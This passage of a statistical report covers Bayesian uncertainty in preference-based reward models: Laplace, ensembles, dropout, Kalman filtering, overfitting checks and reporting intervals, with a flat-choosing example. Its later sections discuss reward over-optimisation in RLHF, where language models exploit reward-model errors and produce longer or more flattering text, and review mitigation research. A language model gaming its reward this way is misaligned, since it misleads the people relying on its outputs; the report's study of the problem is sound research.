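| Ensemble of eight | 86–96% | 0.86–0.95 | 3.5–5.6 seconds |
| Variational network | 84–94% | 0.73–0.91 | 61–124 seconds |

Wang and colleagues use the third column to judge the quality of the uncertainty estimates, but this score rewards overconfidence. If the true probability of a choice is 70%, a model that predicts 70% scores 0.58 on average and a model that predicts 100% scores 0.70. The score does show that the Gaussian process was underconfident. On one problem it predicted 90% of choices correctly but scored only 0.62, which is possible only if its average confidence was at most 72%. On the same problem the ensemble was 92% accurate and scored 0.92. Its average confidence could have been anywhere from 92%, which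 would match its accuracy, to nearly 100%.

Eight networks also give a poor estimate of how two utilities vary together. If the utilities are unrelated, the estimated correlation is typically off by almost 0.4. Wang and colleagues' rule for choosing questions treats the two utilities as independent. This generally worked better than using the correlations when the answers contained errors, but not when they were error-free.

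### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation centres a normal distribution on the most probable weights and uses the curvature of the posterior there to set its width. For a linear last layer with a normal prior of variance 1/λ on each weight, the calculation has four steps:

1. Train the layer with the prior included, to find the most probable weights.
2. For each answer, take the difference Δφ between the two options' features and the predicted choice probability p.
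3. Add up H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) ΔφΔφᵀ, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Use a normal distribution with the trained weights as its mean and the inverse of H as its covariance.

The standard deviation of the utility gap between any two flats is then √(ΔφᵀH⁻¹Δφ), with no need for draws.

The number of entries in H is the square of the number of weights. For the whole flat-scoring network, H has about 24 million entries, which a laptop can handle, but for a language model it would be far too large. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* gives this as one reason to compute H for only the last layer. Another is that H for a whole network may not be a valid inverse covariance.

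The posterior after a few answers may be asymmetric, which a normal distribution can't represent. Suppose a model has one feature, whose weight has a normal prior centred on zero, and the person has picked the flat with one more unit of that feature. The table compares the exact probability that the weight is negative with the Laplace estimate.

| Prior standard deviation | Exact | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
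| 1 | 32% | 33% |
| 3 | 16% | 22% |
| 10 | 5% | 24% |

With a wide prior, the posterior falls steeply towards negative weights and has a long tail of large positive ones, so a normal curve centred on the peak cannot match both sides. Sparse answers and a flexible last layer often produce this shape, so the normal approximation needs a prior that keeps the weights moderate.

### Choosing questions with a Laplace posterior

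The same paper uses a last-layer Laplace posterior to choose which of a language model's answers to compare. The method generates several answers to a prompt, draws one set of last-layer weights from the posterior and takes the answer with the highest utility under those weights. It then chooses a second answer by combining a score for its strength, weighted by α, with a score for how much the predicted result of the comparison varies across the posterior.

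The experiments used a small language model with 70 million weights, and choices from another reward model replaced those of a human annotator. The table shows how often the learned utilities predicted these choices on new pairs.

| Choice of pairs | 1,400 pairs, three runs | 3,500 pairs, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Rival chosen by uncertainty only (α = 0) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
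| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Rival chosen by strength only (α = 1) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Active selection beat random pairs at every setting, but it is unclear how much the posterior contributed. The best result with 3,500 pairs came from the setting that picks the rival without using uncertainty, which suggests that much of the gain may come from comparing strong answers with each other. With 500 test pairs, each run's accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points.

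The evidence is stronger that the network takes less computing time and memory than a Gaussian process. On a standard test function with ten inputs, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 questions, while the network completed all 4,000.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off each hidden unit at random with a fixed probability during training. If the researcher leaves dropout on after training, each pattern of missing units gives a different utility function, so one trained network can provide many of them. The researcher has to score both flats in a pair with the same pattern, or two identical flats would get different utilities.

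The spread of these functions depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the researcher sets. Suppose 64 hidden units contribute equally to a utility gap of 3. With a dropout rate of 0.3 and the usual rescaling, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.25 across dropout patterns, whether the network learned it from 60 answers or 60,000. More answers can narrow the spread only indirectly, by changing how much each unit contributes to the gap, and this narrowing is not guaranteed to happen at the rate Bayes' rule requires.

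### Kalman filtering in a subspace

A Kalman filter keeps a normal distribution over unknown quantities and revises it after each observation. Zhou and Bıyık (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, apply one to a utility network. To keep the covariance matrix small, they let the weights vary in only 200 directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, has five steps:

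1. Train the network on eight warm-up answers and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. Find the main directions in which the snapshots vary, and write the weights as w = w* + Az, where w* is the last snapshot, the columns of A are the directions and z is a list of 200 numbers.
3. Give every entry of z a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 0.07.
4. After a new answer, compute the probability p of the person's choice at the current mean of z, and the slope h of that probability with respect to z.
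5. Add Σh(1 − p)/(hᵀΣh + V) to the mean, where Σ is the current covariance and V is the assumed noise variance, and subtract ΣhhᵀΣ/(hᵀΣh + V) from the covariance.

The filter can then discard the answer, so updates don't slow down as answers accumulate. The full version also repeats the last two steps a few times for each answer and adds a little variance between answers.

The calculation treats a two-way choice as a measurement with normal noise of constant variance V. A choice with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when both options are equally likely. Zhou and Bıyık set V to 0.07, which is correct only when one option has a predicted probability of about 92%. In the earlier example of a single weight with a standard normal prior and one answer, the exact posterior has a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.91. One filter update with V = 0.25 gives 0.40 and 0.89,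 but V = 0.07 gives 0.94 and 0.73, so the mean moves too far and the standard deviation shrinks too much.

In their experiments, the results were sensitive to all the noise settings. When the prior was too wide and V too small, predictions improved over the first few questions and then got steadily worse. When the prior was too narrow and V too large, predictions barely improved.

The filter also represents no uncertainty outside its 200 directions, and its normal distribution has only one peak. How the directions are chosen seems less important. Random directions did as well as those from the snapshots once the subspace was large enough, and they require no warm-up answers.

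### Five methods with sixty answers

Zhou and Bıyık compared the filter with four other methods on 12 control tasks, including simulated running robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and navigation through mazes. For each question, a simulated person chose the better of two 50-step recordings. The setup was close to the flat example, with 60 answers after the eight warm-up ones and a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The simulated person followed the Bradley–Terry model and picked the worse recording in roughly 5–15% of pairs.

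The ensemble had five networks, and the other methods supplied 100 draws each. Zhou and Bıyık ran every method with 12 random seeds, once with random questions and once with questions chosen by information gain. They scored each run by the area under the curve of its log-likelihood on held-out answers, which is higher when a method learns quickly and ends with a good fit.

| Method | Score relative to the filter, chosen questions | Gain from choosing questions |
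|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0 | 0.01, not significant |
| MCMC on the last layer | −0.01, not significant | 0.03 |
| Ensemble | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Laplace on the whole network | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Dropout | −0.25 | −0.02, not significant |

The filter and last-layer MCMC fitted about equally well, but the filter took 12 minutes and MCMC took 780. The paper describes the speed-up as more than 40 times, though these times imply more than 60. Much of the difference arises because the filter uses each answer once, while the other methods reprocess all earlier answers after every question. The speed-up matters much less to someone who fits the model once, after the last answer. When Zhou and Bıyık cut the other methods' training to match the filter's computation, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace all failed to learn, but last-layer MCMC still worked.

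In a smaller test with three seeds, the filter also beat the ensemble when every method had only five draws, so having more draws does not explain its lead. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to held-out answers was 0.80, compared with 0.60 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.73 for one of 100. Dropout stayed between 0.44 and 0.54, no better than tossing a coin.

The settings may account for some of these gaps. Zhou and Bıyık searched for good noise levels for the filter but kept the dropout rate at 0.3 throughout. They gave the Laplace approximation a prior precision of 1,000, which limits each weight's standard deviation to about 0.03 and so allows little uncertainty. They trained the ensemble with a standard optimiser at its default settings, without weight decay.

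The evidence on calibration is more limited, since the main test covers one task and three seeds. In that test, the filter had the lowest calibration error, and the ensemble with chosen questions had the lowest mean squared error in its probabilities. Zhou and Bıyık also trained control policies on the utilities learned by each method. The policies performed about equally well in these tasks, despite the differences in fit.

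Zhou and Bıyık then replaced the simulated answers with crowd-sourced ones from real people. Every method fitted poorly, and choosing the questions no longer helped any of them. They suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a distribution with a single peak can't represent. Such differences would also make the pooled answers hard to predict with any single utility function, however good its posterior. But the annotators may have cared about something that the model's sum of step-by-step utilities can't express, or made errors that depend on more than the utility gap. Testing the methods on sixty answers from one person would help separate these explanations.

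### Uncertainty in language-model reward models

Yang and colleagues compared four methods using far more data and much larger networks. They trained reward models on 62,000, 77,000 or 273,000 pairs and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Largest language model, in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of a frozen model | 32 billion |
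| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of compact adjustments throughout the model | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 dropout patterns before the final layer | 4 billion |
| Laplace | Linear last layer on top of a frozen model | 32 billion |

Their main score uses an upper and a lower bound on each text's utility. A prediction counts as confident if the two texts' ranges do not overlap. The score rises with confident correct predictions, falls with confident wrong ones, and is adjusted for overall accuracy.

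Laplace scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on the 62,000-pair dataset. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can change the features. Scores rose with model size up to a point, but confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose.

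The earlier training works like a prior learned from other people, and it would probably matter even more with sixty answers. The ranking of the methods is less likely to carry over, because tens of thousands of pairs determine far more of the last layer than sixty answers would.

The methods' predicted probabilities were typically within 10 percentage points of the observed frequencies on average. The utility bounds also scored well, but the measure penalises only bounds that are too tight, so very wide bounds would score well too. The Laplace bounds are not true posterior intervals. To reduce the computation needed for updates, Yang and colleagues drop the factor p(1 − p) from H, which overstates the information in a toss-up answer by a factor of four and in a choice predicted at 95% by a factor of 21. They set the bounds at half a standard deviation, compared with two standard deviations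 for the ensemble of heads and dropout.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also found that no standard method was consistently best. On three preference datasets, ensembles and dropout generally helped identify the more reliable predictions, but how much they helped varied with the dataset and the measure.

### What held-out answers cannot reveal

None of these studies compares a substitute with the exact posterior. They mostly score predictions of single held-out answers, and these scores depend only on the average choice probability across the draws. A method can therefore fail to separate choice noise from model uncertainty without lowering its score.

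Predicting pairs of answers would expose the confusion. A model with a probability of 50% in every draw and a model with 95% in half the draws and 5% in the rest both predict a single answer with 50% probability. But if the person answers the same question twice, the first model predicts agreement half the time and the second predicts it 90% of the time. Repeated or closely related questions can therefore distinguish the two models.

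Another limitation is that the simulated answers came from the choice model that the methods assumed, or from one very close to it. They therefore show how well a method works when that assumption is right. The crowd-sourced test shows that a method that succeeds under those conditions may not succeed with people.

Researchers can compare these substitutes directly with the posterior when the model is small. With a last layer of 64 weights and 60 answers, they can use long MCMC chains as the reference. They can then check whether each substitute gives the right standard deviation for utility gaps between flats that the person never compared. Zhou and Bıyık's last-layer MCMC could have been the reference for a last-layer Laplace approximation, but they applied Laplace to the whole network.

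### Which method to use

The best choice depends mainly on how soon the researcher needs the next posterior.

| Answers | Uncertain weights | Time per update | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a few hundred | Last layer, up to a few hundred | Minutes | MCMC |
| Up to a few hundred | Last layer, up to a few thousand | About a second | Laplace, with a prior that keeps weights moderate |
| Up to a few hundred | Whole network, thousands | Minutes to hours | MCMC started from trained networks |
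| Up to a few hundred | Whole network, thousands | Seconds to minutes | Ensemble of about 20, each pulled towards its starting weights |
| Dozens or more, one at a time | Whole network, thousands | About a second | Kalman filter, with noise settings tested on simulated answers |
| Tens of thousands | Head on a language model | Hours | Laplace or an ensemble of heads, on a model already trained on preferences |

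Variational inference isn't in the table because Wang and colleagues' version took at least ten times as long as the ensemble and predicted no better. For variational inference with a proper choice model, a weight of 1 on the prior term is a good starting point. Dropout is an option for a large network that already includes it, but it did badly with sixty answers. For language models, lasgroup's Python package *RewardUQ* implements all four methods that Yang and colleagues compared.

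Training an ensemble first wastes little work, because its networks can later serve as starting points for Markov chains. If the chains then give a much wider range of utilities than the ensemble did for flats that were not in the questionnaire, the ensemble's range was too narrow.

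## Checking for overfitting

A network with thousands of weights can easily fit sixty answers almost perfectly, so a close fit proves little. The network may still predict new answers badly, and even if it predicts them well, it may recommend a poor flat.

### When the best fit is infinite

Suppose a person picks flat A over B, B over C and A over C. We can give the flats utilities of k, 0 and −k, and look for the k that makes these answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry model with a precision of 1.

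| k | Log-likelihood of the three answers | Cost of a later answer of C over A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.08 | 0.7 |
| 1 | −0.75 | 2.1 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 6.0 |
| 10 | −0.0001 | 20.0 |

The log-likelihood rises towards zero as k grows, so no finite k fits best. This is dangerous because the person may later pick C over A. Moving from k = 1 to k = 3 raises the log-likelihood of the first three answers by 0.65, but lowers the log-likelihood of that fourth answer by 3.9 (last column). Refitting to all four answers gives k = 0.42 and a probability of only 70% for A over C.

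Statisticians call data separable if some setting of the model's parameters predicts every answer correctly. Ford showed in 1957 that the estimates for a table of utilities are all finite if and only if the options cannot be divided into two groups such that the same group won every comparison between them. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, turn this into a check that a computer can run before fitting. The check draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. If arrows lead from A to B and also back, possibly through other options, the estimated gap between them is finite. If they lead only from A to B, the fitted probability of A over B is 1. If they lead neither way, the answers do not constrain that probability.

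Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that an option that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite utility even when the comparison graph is connected. Sixty answers about 100 flats always fail Ford's test, because the test requires every flat to win at least once, and each comparison has only one winner.

Linear functions and networks share information between flats, so they can pass where a table fails, but more features make separation more likely. By Cover's theorem, a linear utility function with 30 features has a 50% chance of perfectly fitting 60 coin-toss answers, and one with 60 features can always fit them. With 10 features, the chance is about one in 40 million. Real answers reflect preferences, so they are separable more often than coin tosses. Separation can also be partial. If the flat with a balcony won every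 comparison in which only one flat had a balcony, the estimated weight on balconies is infinite even if the other weights are finite.

### Priors, weight decay and early stopping

A prior makes very large utilities improbable, which stops k from growing without limit. With independent normal priors of standard deviation s on the three utilities, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood minus k²/s². Weight decay limits a network's weights in the same way, since it is equivalent to a normal prior on them. Early stopping keeps the utilities moderate without a prior, because training starts with small utilities and increases them a little at each step.

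The example shows how closely the two can correspond. The last column gives the number of gradient-descent steps needed to reach the same k, using a step size of 0.1, equal starting utilities and no prior.

| Prior standard deviation s | Most probable k | A over C | Steps to the same k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.97 | about 40 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.999 | about 280 |
| No prior | Infinite | 1 | Never |

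Progress slows sharply because answers the model already fits well barely change the utilities. Reaching k = 10 would take about 220,000 steps. A researcher who trains for a few hundred steps and gets sensible utilities may therefore be relying on early stopping without knowing it.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies early stopping for linear models with at least as many features as training examples. This setting is close to the one in this report, because Bradley–Terry with a linear utility function is a logistic regression on feature differences. The paper proves that with an ideal stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate. Without stopping, the expected log loss on new examples is infinite and the probabilities stay wrong.

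Early stopping can improve accuracy as well as confidence. For a broad class of these problems, the number of examples needed to get close to the best possible error rate grows polynomially if training is stopped early, but at least exponentially for any method that fits every training example.

The correspondence with weight decay is looser in general than in the three-flat example. Wu and colleagues show that, with matched settings, the two methods give weight vectors whose lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and whose directions differ by at most 45 degrees. If feature differences point in random directions, two sets of weights 45 degrees apart rank a quarter of all pairs differently. The proof requires a convex loss, so it covers a linear last layer but not a whole network.

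With sixty answers, an explicit prior is usually a better choice than early stopping. The ideal stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so the researcher stops training when the loss on held-out answers rises. With only a dozen held-out answers, that loss is very noisy. With a prior, the researcher can fit the model to all sixty answers and get a posterior over utility functions, whereas early stopping yields only a single utility function.

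Penalizing a reward model for departing from a prior can matter more than having it output a distribution. Hong and colleagues' prompt-based reward model outputs a beta distribution, which a penalty in training pulls towards a uniform prior. Without the penalty, the model still output a beta distribution, but it matched the mix of preferences in its prompt about as poorly as a version trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

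### Three ways to hold out answers

The basic test is to hide some answers, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. The choice of which answers to hide determines what the test measures.

| What to hide | What the test measures | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Predictions about flats that appear in other answers | Repeats of a question end up on both sides of the split |
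| Every answer about certain flats | Predictions about new flats | Few hidden answers compare two new flats |
| Every answer from certain people | Predictions about new people | There may be only a handful of people |

Holding out some of the pairs gives the easiest test to pass, because even a table with one utility per flat can often predict how two flats compare from the answers about other pairs. The test is fair if the goal is only to rank a fixed list.

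Anyone who plans to score new flats needs the split by option. A table can do no better than chance on two flats it has never seen, so this split shows whether the network has learned anything from the descriptions. But hiding 20 of 100 flats removes about 22 of 60 answers about random pairs from the training set. Only two or three of those 22 compare two hidden flats, and the rest compare a hidden flat with a familiar one.

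Splitting the data by person is a way to test pooled models and priors learned from other people. To test a pooled model, the researcher fits it to everyone except one person and predicts all of that person's answers. For a learned prior, the fairer test is to update the model on the held-out person's first ten answers and predict the rest, since that is how the prior will be used.

With so few answers, cross-validation makes better use of them than a single split. The researcher divides the sixty answers into five groups of twelve and fits the model five times, each time leaving out a different group and testing the model on it. In each round, the researcher has to make any choices about the network or the prior using only the training answers. Otherwise, the test answers help select the model they are used to evaluate. If active selection chose most of the questions, the randomly chosen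 pairs reserved for checking give a better estimate of performance on ordinary pairs than cross-validation does.

### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy depends only on which option the model favours, so in the three-flat example k = 1 and k = 10 have identical accuracy on any test, although k = 10 is far too confident. The log score also depends on how confident the model is. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over the held-out answers, so lower is better. A model that always gives both options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69.

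Suppose three models each predict 14 of 20 held-out answers correctly, and each is equally confident about every answer.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.61 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.93 |
| 99.9% | 70% | 2.07 |

The second and third models score worse than a coin flip even though they predict most answers correctly. For a Bayesian model, the probability that should be scored is the average over the posterior draws. Calibration measures are another way to check for overconfidence, but they need more answers than a short questionnaire provides.

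A utility network should at least predict answers better than a coin flip, but comparing it with a linear utility function matters more. In one of the kidney studies, the linear function clearly beat the network. A simple rule such as "always pick the cheaper flat" is also a useful comparison. If the rule predicts 75% of the answers, a network that predicts 76% has added very little.

These comparisons are imprecise. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). An accuracy of 70% on 20 answers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be 55% or 85%. Cross-validation over all sixty answers reduces the standard error to about 6 points. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take about 340 held-out answers, more than most people would be willing to give.

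Comparing two models on the same answers helps somewhat, because only the answers on which they disagree count. Suppose a network gets 15 of 20 right and a linear function gets 13. They disagree on four answers, and the network is right on three of those. If the models were equally good, the network would still do at least this well on those four answers 31% of the time. This test therefore can't show which model is better, and the linear function is easier to defend because it is simpler.

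### Errors that more answers do not cure

Held-out answers usually come from the same questionnaire as the training answers, so both contain the same accidental correlations. If every cheap flat in the questions was also in the suburbs, a model that has learned "prefers the suburbs" will pass the test even if the person only cares about rent. A feature that correlates with the preferred options but isn't the reason for the preference is called spurious.

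In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built this problem into simulated robot tasks. Each scene has two cubes, and a simulated person always prefers the recording in which the robot handles the larger one. In the training pairs for a picking task, the larger cube is always red. A Bradley–Terry model trained on 1,000 such pairs predicted 98% of new pairs of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to 54% when the colours were swapped. A version that learned from camera images scored 83% before the swap and 17% after it, so it apparently relied almost entirely on colour.

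The number of training pairs also varied, from 200 to 2,000 per task. The models in this test learned picking and placing at once, and in the placing task the larger cube was always blue. The table gives the accuracy after the colours were swapped.

| Pairs per task | Bradley–Terry, picking | Bradley–Terry, placing | With reasons, picking | With reasons, placing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57% | 67% | 73% | 75% |
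| 500 | 63% | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 69% | 77% | 91% | 92% |

Hwang and colleagues say the ordinary models quickly reach a ceiling. That fits the placing task, where accuracy levelled off after about 500 pairs, better than the picking task, where it was still rising slowly. Even so, ten times as many pairs raised accuracy by only 10 to 12 points. Some improvement is possible here because the two tasks pair size with opposite colours, so only size explains the choices in both. With a single task in which size and colour were perfectly correlated, no number of answers could show which of them explained the choices.

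The last two columns come from a method that collects a reason with each answer, here "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space of features. Training then splits each recording's features into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, and requires the first part to explain the choice and the second to contribute equally to both options. The method still reached 78% on the swapped picking task when only a quarter of the 1,000 pairs had reasons. The test was favourable, though, because the simulated person always gave the same true reason, and real people may give a reason that sounds good instead of the true one.

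For flats, a simpler remedy is to ask about a cheap flat in the centre and an expensive one in the suburbs. A researcher can find such gaps before asking any questions by checking which features always differ together in the planned pairs. Low connectivity indicates this problem. After the questionnaire, holding out pairs that break the correlation and testing the model on them shows which explanation the model learned, provided that a few such pairs exist.

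The posterior should also give some warning. If rent and location explain the answers equally well and the prior favours neither, some draws will rely on rent and others on location, so their predictions for the cheap flat in the centre will differ. More answers of the same kind won't remove this difference. A single trained network doesn't show it, because training produces only one explanation or one mixture of the two.

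### The highest estimate is usually too high

Some errors do little harm until someone uses the fitted function to choose an option. Each estimated utility is the true utility plus an error, and the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose utility was overestimated. Suppose the options are flats whose true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimation errors are independent with the same standard deviation.

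| Flats searched | Average estimate for the top flat | Its average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Searching more flats still finds better ones, but the model also overestimates the top-scoring flat by more. A test on held-out pairs wouldn't reveal this, because random pairs rarely include that flat. The problem is worse when the model's errors are larger for some flats than for others, since the top-scoring flat is then often one of those it predicts least reliably.

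Bayesian posterior means correct for this if the model is right. In the example, the posterior mean is half the raw estimate, so the top flat among 100 has an average posterior mean of 1.8, which matches its average true utility. If the model wrongly assumed a prior standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the average posterior mean would be 3.2. The correction therefore depends on an accurate prior, and an error in the prior has its largest effect on the top-ranked option, which is the one the person is about to choose.

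Training a language model against a reward model is a far more intensive search, because the language model can produce texts unlike any in the comparisons. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) credit Gao and colleagues (2023) with establishing the typical pattern. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps diverging from that of a stronger "gold" model that stands in for human judgment. This is known as reward over-optimisation or reward hacking, and the resulting texts are often longer or more flattering instead of better. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles reduced the problem if their scores were combined cautiously. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions but noted that ensemble members can share the same mistakes.

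### Non-negative reward models

Another approach is to change the utility function so that it has fewer errors to exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) write the utility of a text as a sum over 1,024 factors. Each factor's strength in the text is multiplied by a weight that is the same for all texts. The strengths and weights cannot be negative, and gamma priors push most of them towards zero. They hope that each text will activate only a few meaningful factors and that spurious factors will get almost no weight. They approximate the posterior with variational inference.

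In a test for over-optimisation, a language model wrote up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and a separate gold reward model scored that pick. With one of the two language models tested, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its own picks the highest scores of the three reward models compared, but those picks got the lowest gold scores. The non-negative model's picks got the highest gold scores. The non-negative model also relied less on length. On pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, its utilities had a correlation of 0.12 with length, compared with 0.49 for Bradley–Terry.

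The method looks promising for smaller datasets too. On RewardBench, a model trained with it on 1,000 pairs matched the accuracy of an ordinary model trained on 20,000. But 1,000 is still many more than sixty, and the ordinary model's accuracy wasn't far above chance.

The Bayesian part's contribution is less clear. The training objective multiplies the prior terms by only 0.00001. When Duan and colleagues made that factor ten times smaller, accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7%, about the same as the 72.5% in the main experiment and well above the 64.5% for Bradley–Terry. This suggests that most of the improvement over Bradley–Terry comes from the non-negative form. But they also trained the non-negative model with a learning rate five times that of the baselines, which may explain part of the improvement.

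The evaluation included human judges, which is rare in this literature. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers. They preferred the language model trained on the non-negative utilities 51% of the time and the same model before this training 31% of the time, and they judged the rest to be ties. The result shows that the training helped, but a language model trained on ordinary Bradley–Terry utilities might have done as well.

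### Should uncertainty raise a score or lower it?

Once each option has a mean utility μ and a standard deviation σ across the posterior draws, the researcher has to decide what to maximise. Hahami and colleagues derive two opposite rules for normally distributed uncertainty:

optimistic score = μ + σ²/(2β), pessimistic score = μ − σ²/(2β)

In language-model training, β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. For someone choosing from a list of flats, β sets how much uncertainty counts. Here is how the rules rank two flats with β = 1.

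| Rule | Flat A (mean 2, standard deviation 0.5) | Flat B (mean 1.5, standard deviation 2) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2.1 | 3.5 | B |
| Mean only | 2.0 | 1.5 | A |
| Pessimistic | 1.9 | −0.5 | A |

The optimistic rule comes from a Bayesian model of choice. Suppose the probability that an option is "optimal" is proportional to exp(utility/β). If the utility is uncertain, Bayes' rule requires averaging this probability over the posterior. The exponential gets steeper as utility rises, so a chance of very high utility raises the average more than an equal chance of very low utility lowers it, and the rule therefore favors uncertain options.

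The pessimistic rule scores an option by its average utility under a less favourable distribution than the posterior, plus a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two. The distribution is chosen to make this total as low as possible, and the penalty limits how far it can move from the posterior. The score approaches the posterior mean as β grows, and the utility under the least favourable posterior draw as β approaches zero. The rules Coste and colleagues used to combine ensembles (the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance) are all special cases or approximations of this one.

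The usual training objective is the average utility minus the penalty. Averaging this over the posterior gives the mean, with no bonus or deduction for uncertainty, so neither rule follows from uncertainty alone. The optimistic rule also assumes that exp(utility/β) is a probability, and the pessimistic rule assumes an opponent. The choice between them therefore depends on what the researcher is worried about.

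The case for pessimism is that the posterior may be wrong, and a search for the highest score will find the places where it is most wrong. Those places are likely to be far from the training answers, where σ should be large, and an optimistic rule adds a bonus there. Optimism makes more sense while the researcher is still asking questions, because trying an uncertain option can reveal that it is excellent, and a mistake only wastes a question. The drawback of pessimism is that most flats are still uncertain after sixty answers, so a strongly pessimistic rule will recommend something similar to the flats in the questionnaire and may never suggest one the person would love.

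Pessimism also depends on reliable uncertainty estimates. If every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, σ is small and the deduction doesn't correct it. Hahami and colleagues add that with five members, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the rules on data.

With pairwise comparisons, the uncertainty of a single utility also has no fixed meaning. Because of the shift ambiguity, the researcher can set any one flat's utility to zero in every draw. That flat then has a standard deviation of zero, so nothing is deducted from its score for uncertainty. A pessimistic score should therefore use the utility gap between each flat and a meaningful fixed reference, such as the person's current flat. The score then measures the model's confidence that moving would be an improvement.

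A few more questions can test the recommendation, whichever rule produces it. The researcher asks the person to compare the highest-scoring flats with ordinary ones. If the model gave the top flats a 95% chance of winning each of ten comparisons and they win only six, that result had a probability of about one in a thousand under the model. The researcher then adds the new answers to the training data, as was done with the recording of an idle agent in Seaquest, and repeats the test with the new top flats.

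## Reporting posterior uncertainty

The most common mistake in reporting a fitted utility function is to put a separate error bar on each option's utility. Suppose three posterior draws give flats A and B utilities of (5, 4), (1, 0) and (−3, −4). A's utility is exactly 1 higher in every draw, so the person chooses A with a probability of 0.73, and there is no model uncertainty about this pair. But A's utility has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4, so an error bar of one standard deviation either way runs from −3 to 5, and B's runs from −4 to 4. These bars overlap almost completely, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the model can't tell which flat the person prefers.

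The bars are wide because of the shift ambiguity. The three draws describe the same preference and differ only by a constant, which cancels when we subtract one utility from the other:

variance of A − B = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The variance of the difference between two utilities is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If both variances and the covariance are 16, the variance of the difference is 16 + 16 − 32 = 0. Separate error bars for the two utilities leave out the covariance, so readers can't calculate the variance of the difference from them.

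### Bounds built from separate bars

*RewardUQ* gives each text separate upper and lower utilities and uses them to calculate bounds on choice probabilities. For the highest plausible probability of choosing A, it puts A's upper utility and B's lower utility into the Bradley–Terry formula. For the lowest, it uses A's lower utility and B's upper utility. With bars of one standard deviation, the three draws above give utility gaps of 5 − (−4) = 9 and −3 − 4 = −7, so the bounds run from 0.001 to 0.9999.

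This does little harm if the draws share a common zero and the two utilities vary roughly independently. If their standard deviations are also equal, the range of gaps is only 1.4 times as wide as it should be. The range is never too narrow, because the standard deviation of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two standard deviations. Someone who only wants a cautious bound can therefore use the method.

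*RewardUQ* trains its ensembles of small networks with a penalty that pulls the two utilities in each training pair towards a sum of zero, which is meant to give the networks a common zero. Fully centring the pair in the example would give A and B utilities of 0.5 and −0.5 in every draw, and both bounds would be 0.73. The paper calls this step crucial and often overlooked, but the best settings found in its search had no penalty for some of the language models.

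The Laplace approximation has a similar problem. Suppose two texts have features (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and the first feature never differs within a compared pair. The answers then contain no information about the first weight, so its variance stays at the prior value of 1, while the variance of the second weight has fallen to 0.04. Each utility has a standard deviation of 3.0, but the gap between them has a standard deviation of only 0.2. Computing the gap's standard deviation directly takes no more work than computing the two separate ones.

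The harm is greatest when a decision depends on whether the bars overlap. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident only if the bars don't overlap, so it would label the prediction that A is preferred to B as unconfident in the three-draw example. A researcher who used the same rule to choose the next question might waste questions on pairs that earlier answers had already settled.

### A model table

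*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that uncertainty may concern a parameter, a choice probability, a ranking or the value of a policy. A report should therefore state which quantity each interval describes. Suppose ten posterior draws give three flats the following utilities, with the person's current flat fixed at 0. A real analysis would use a thousand draws or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

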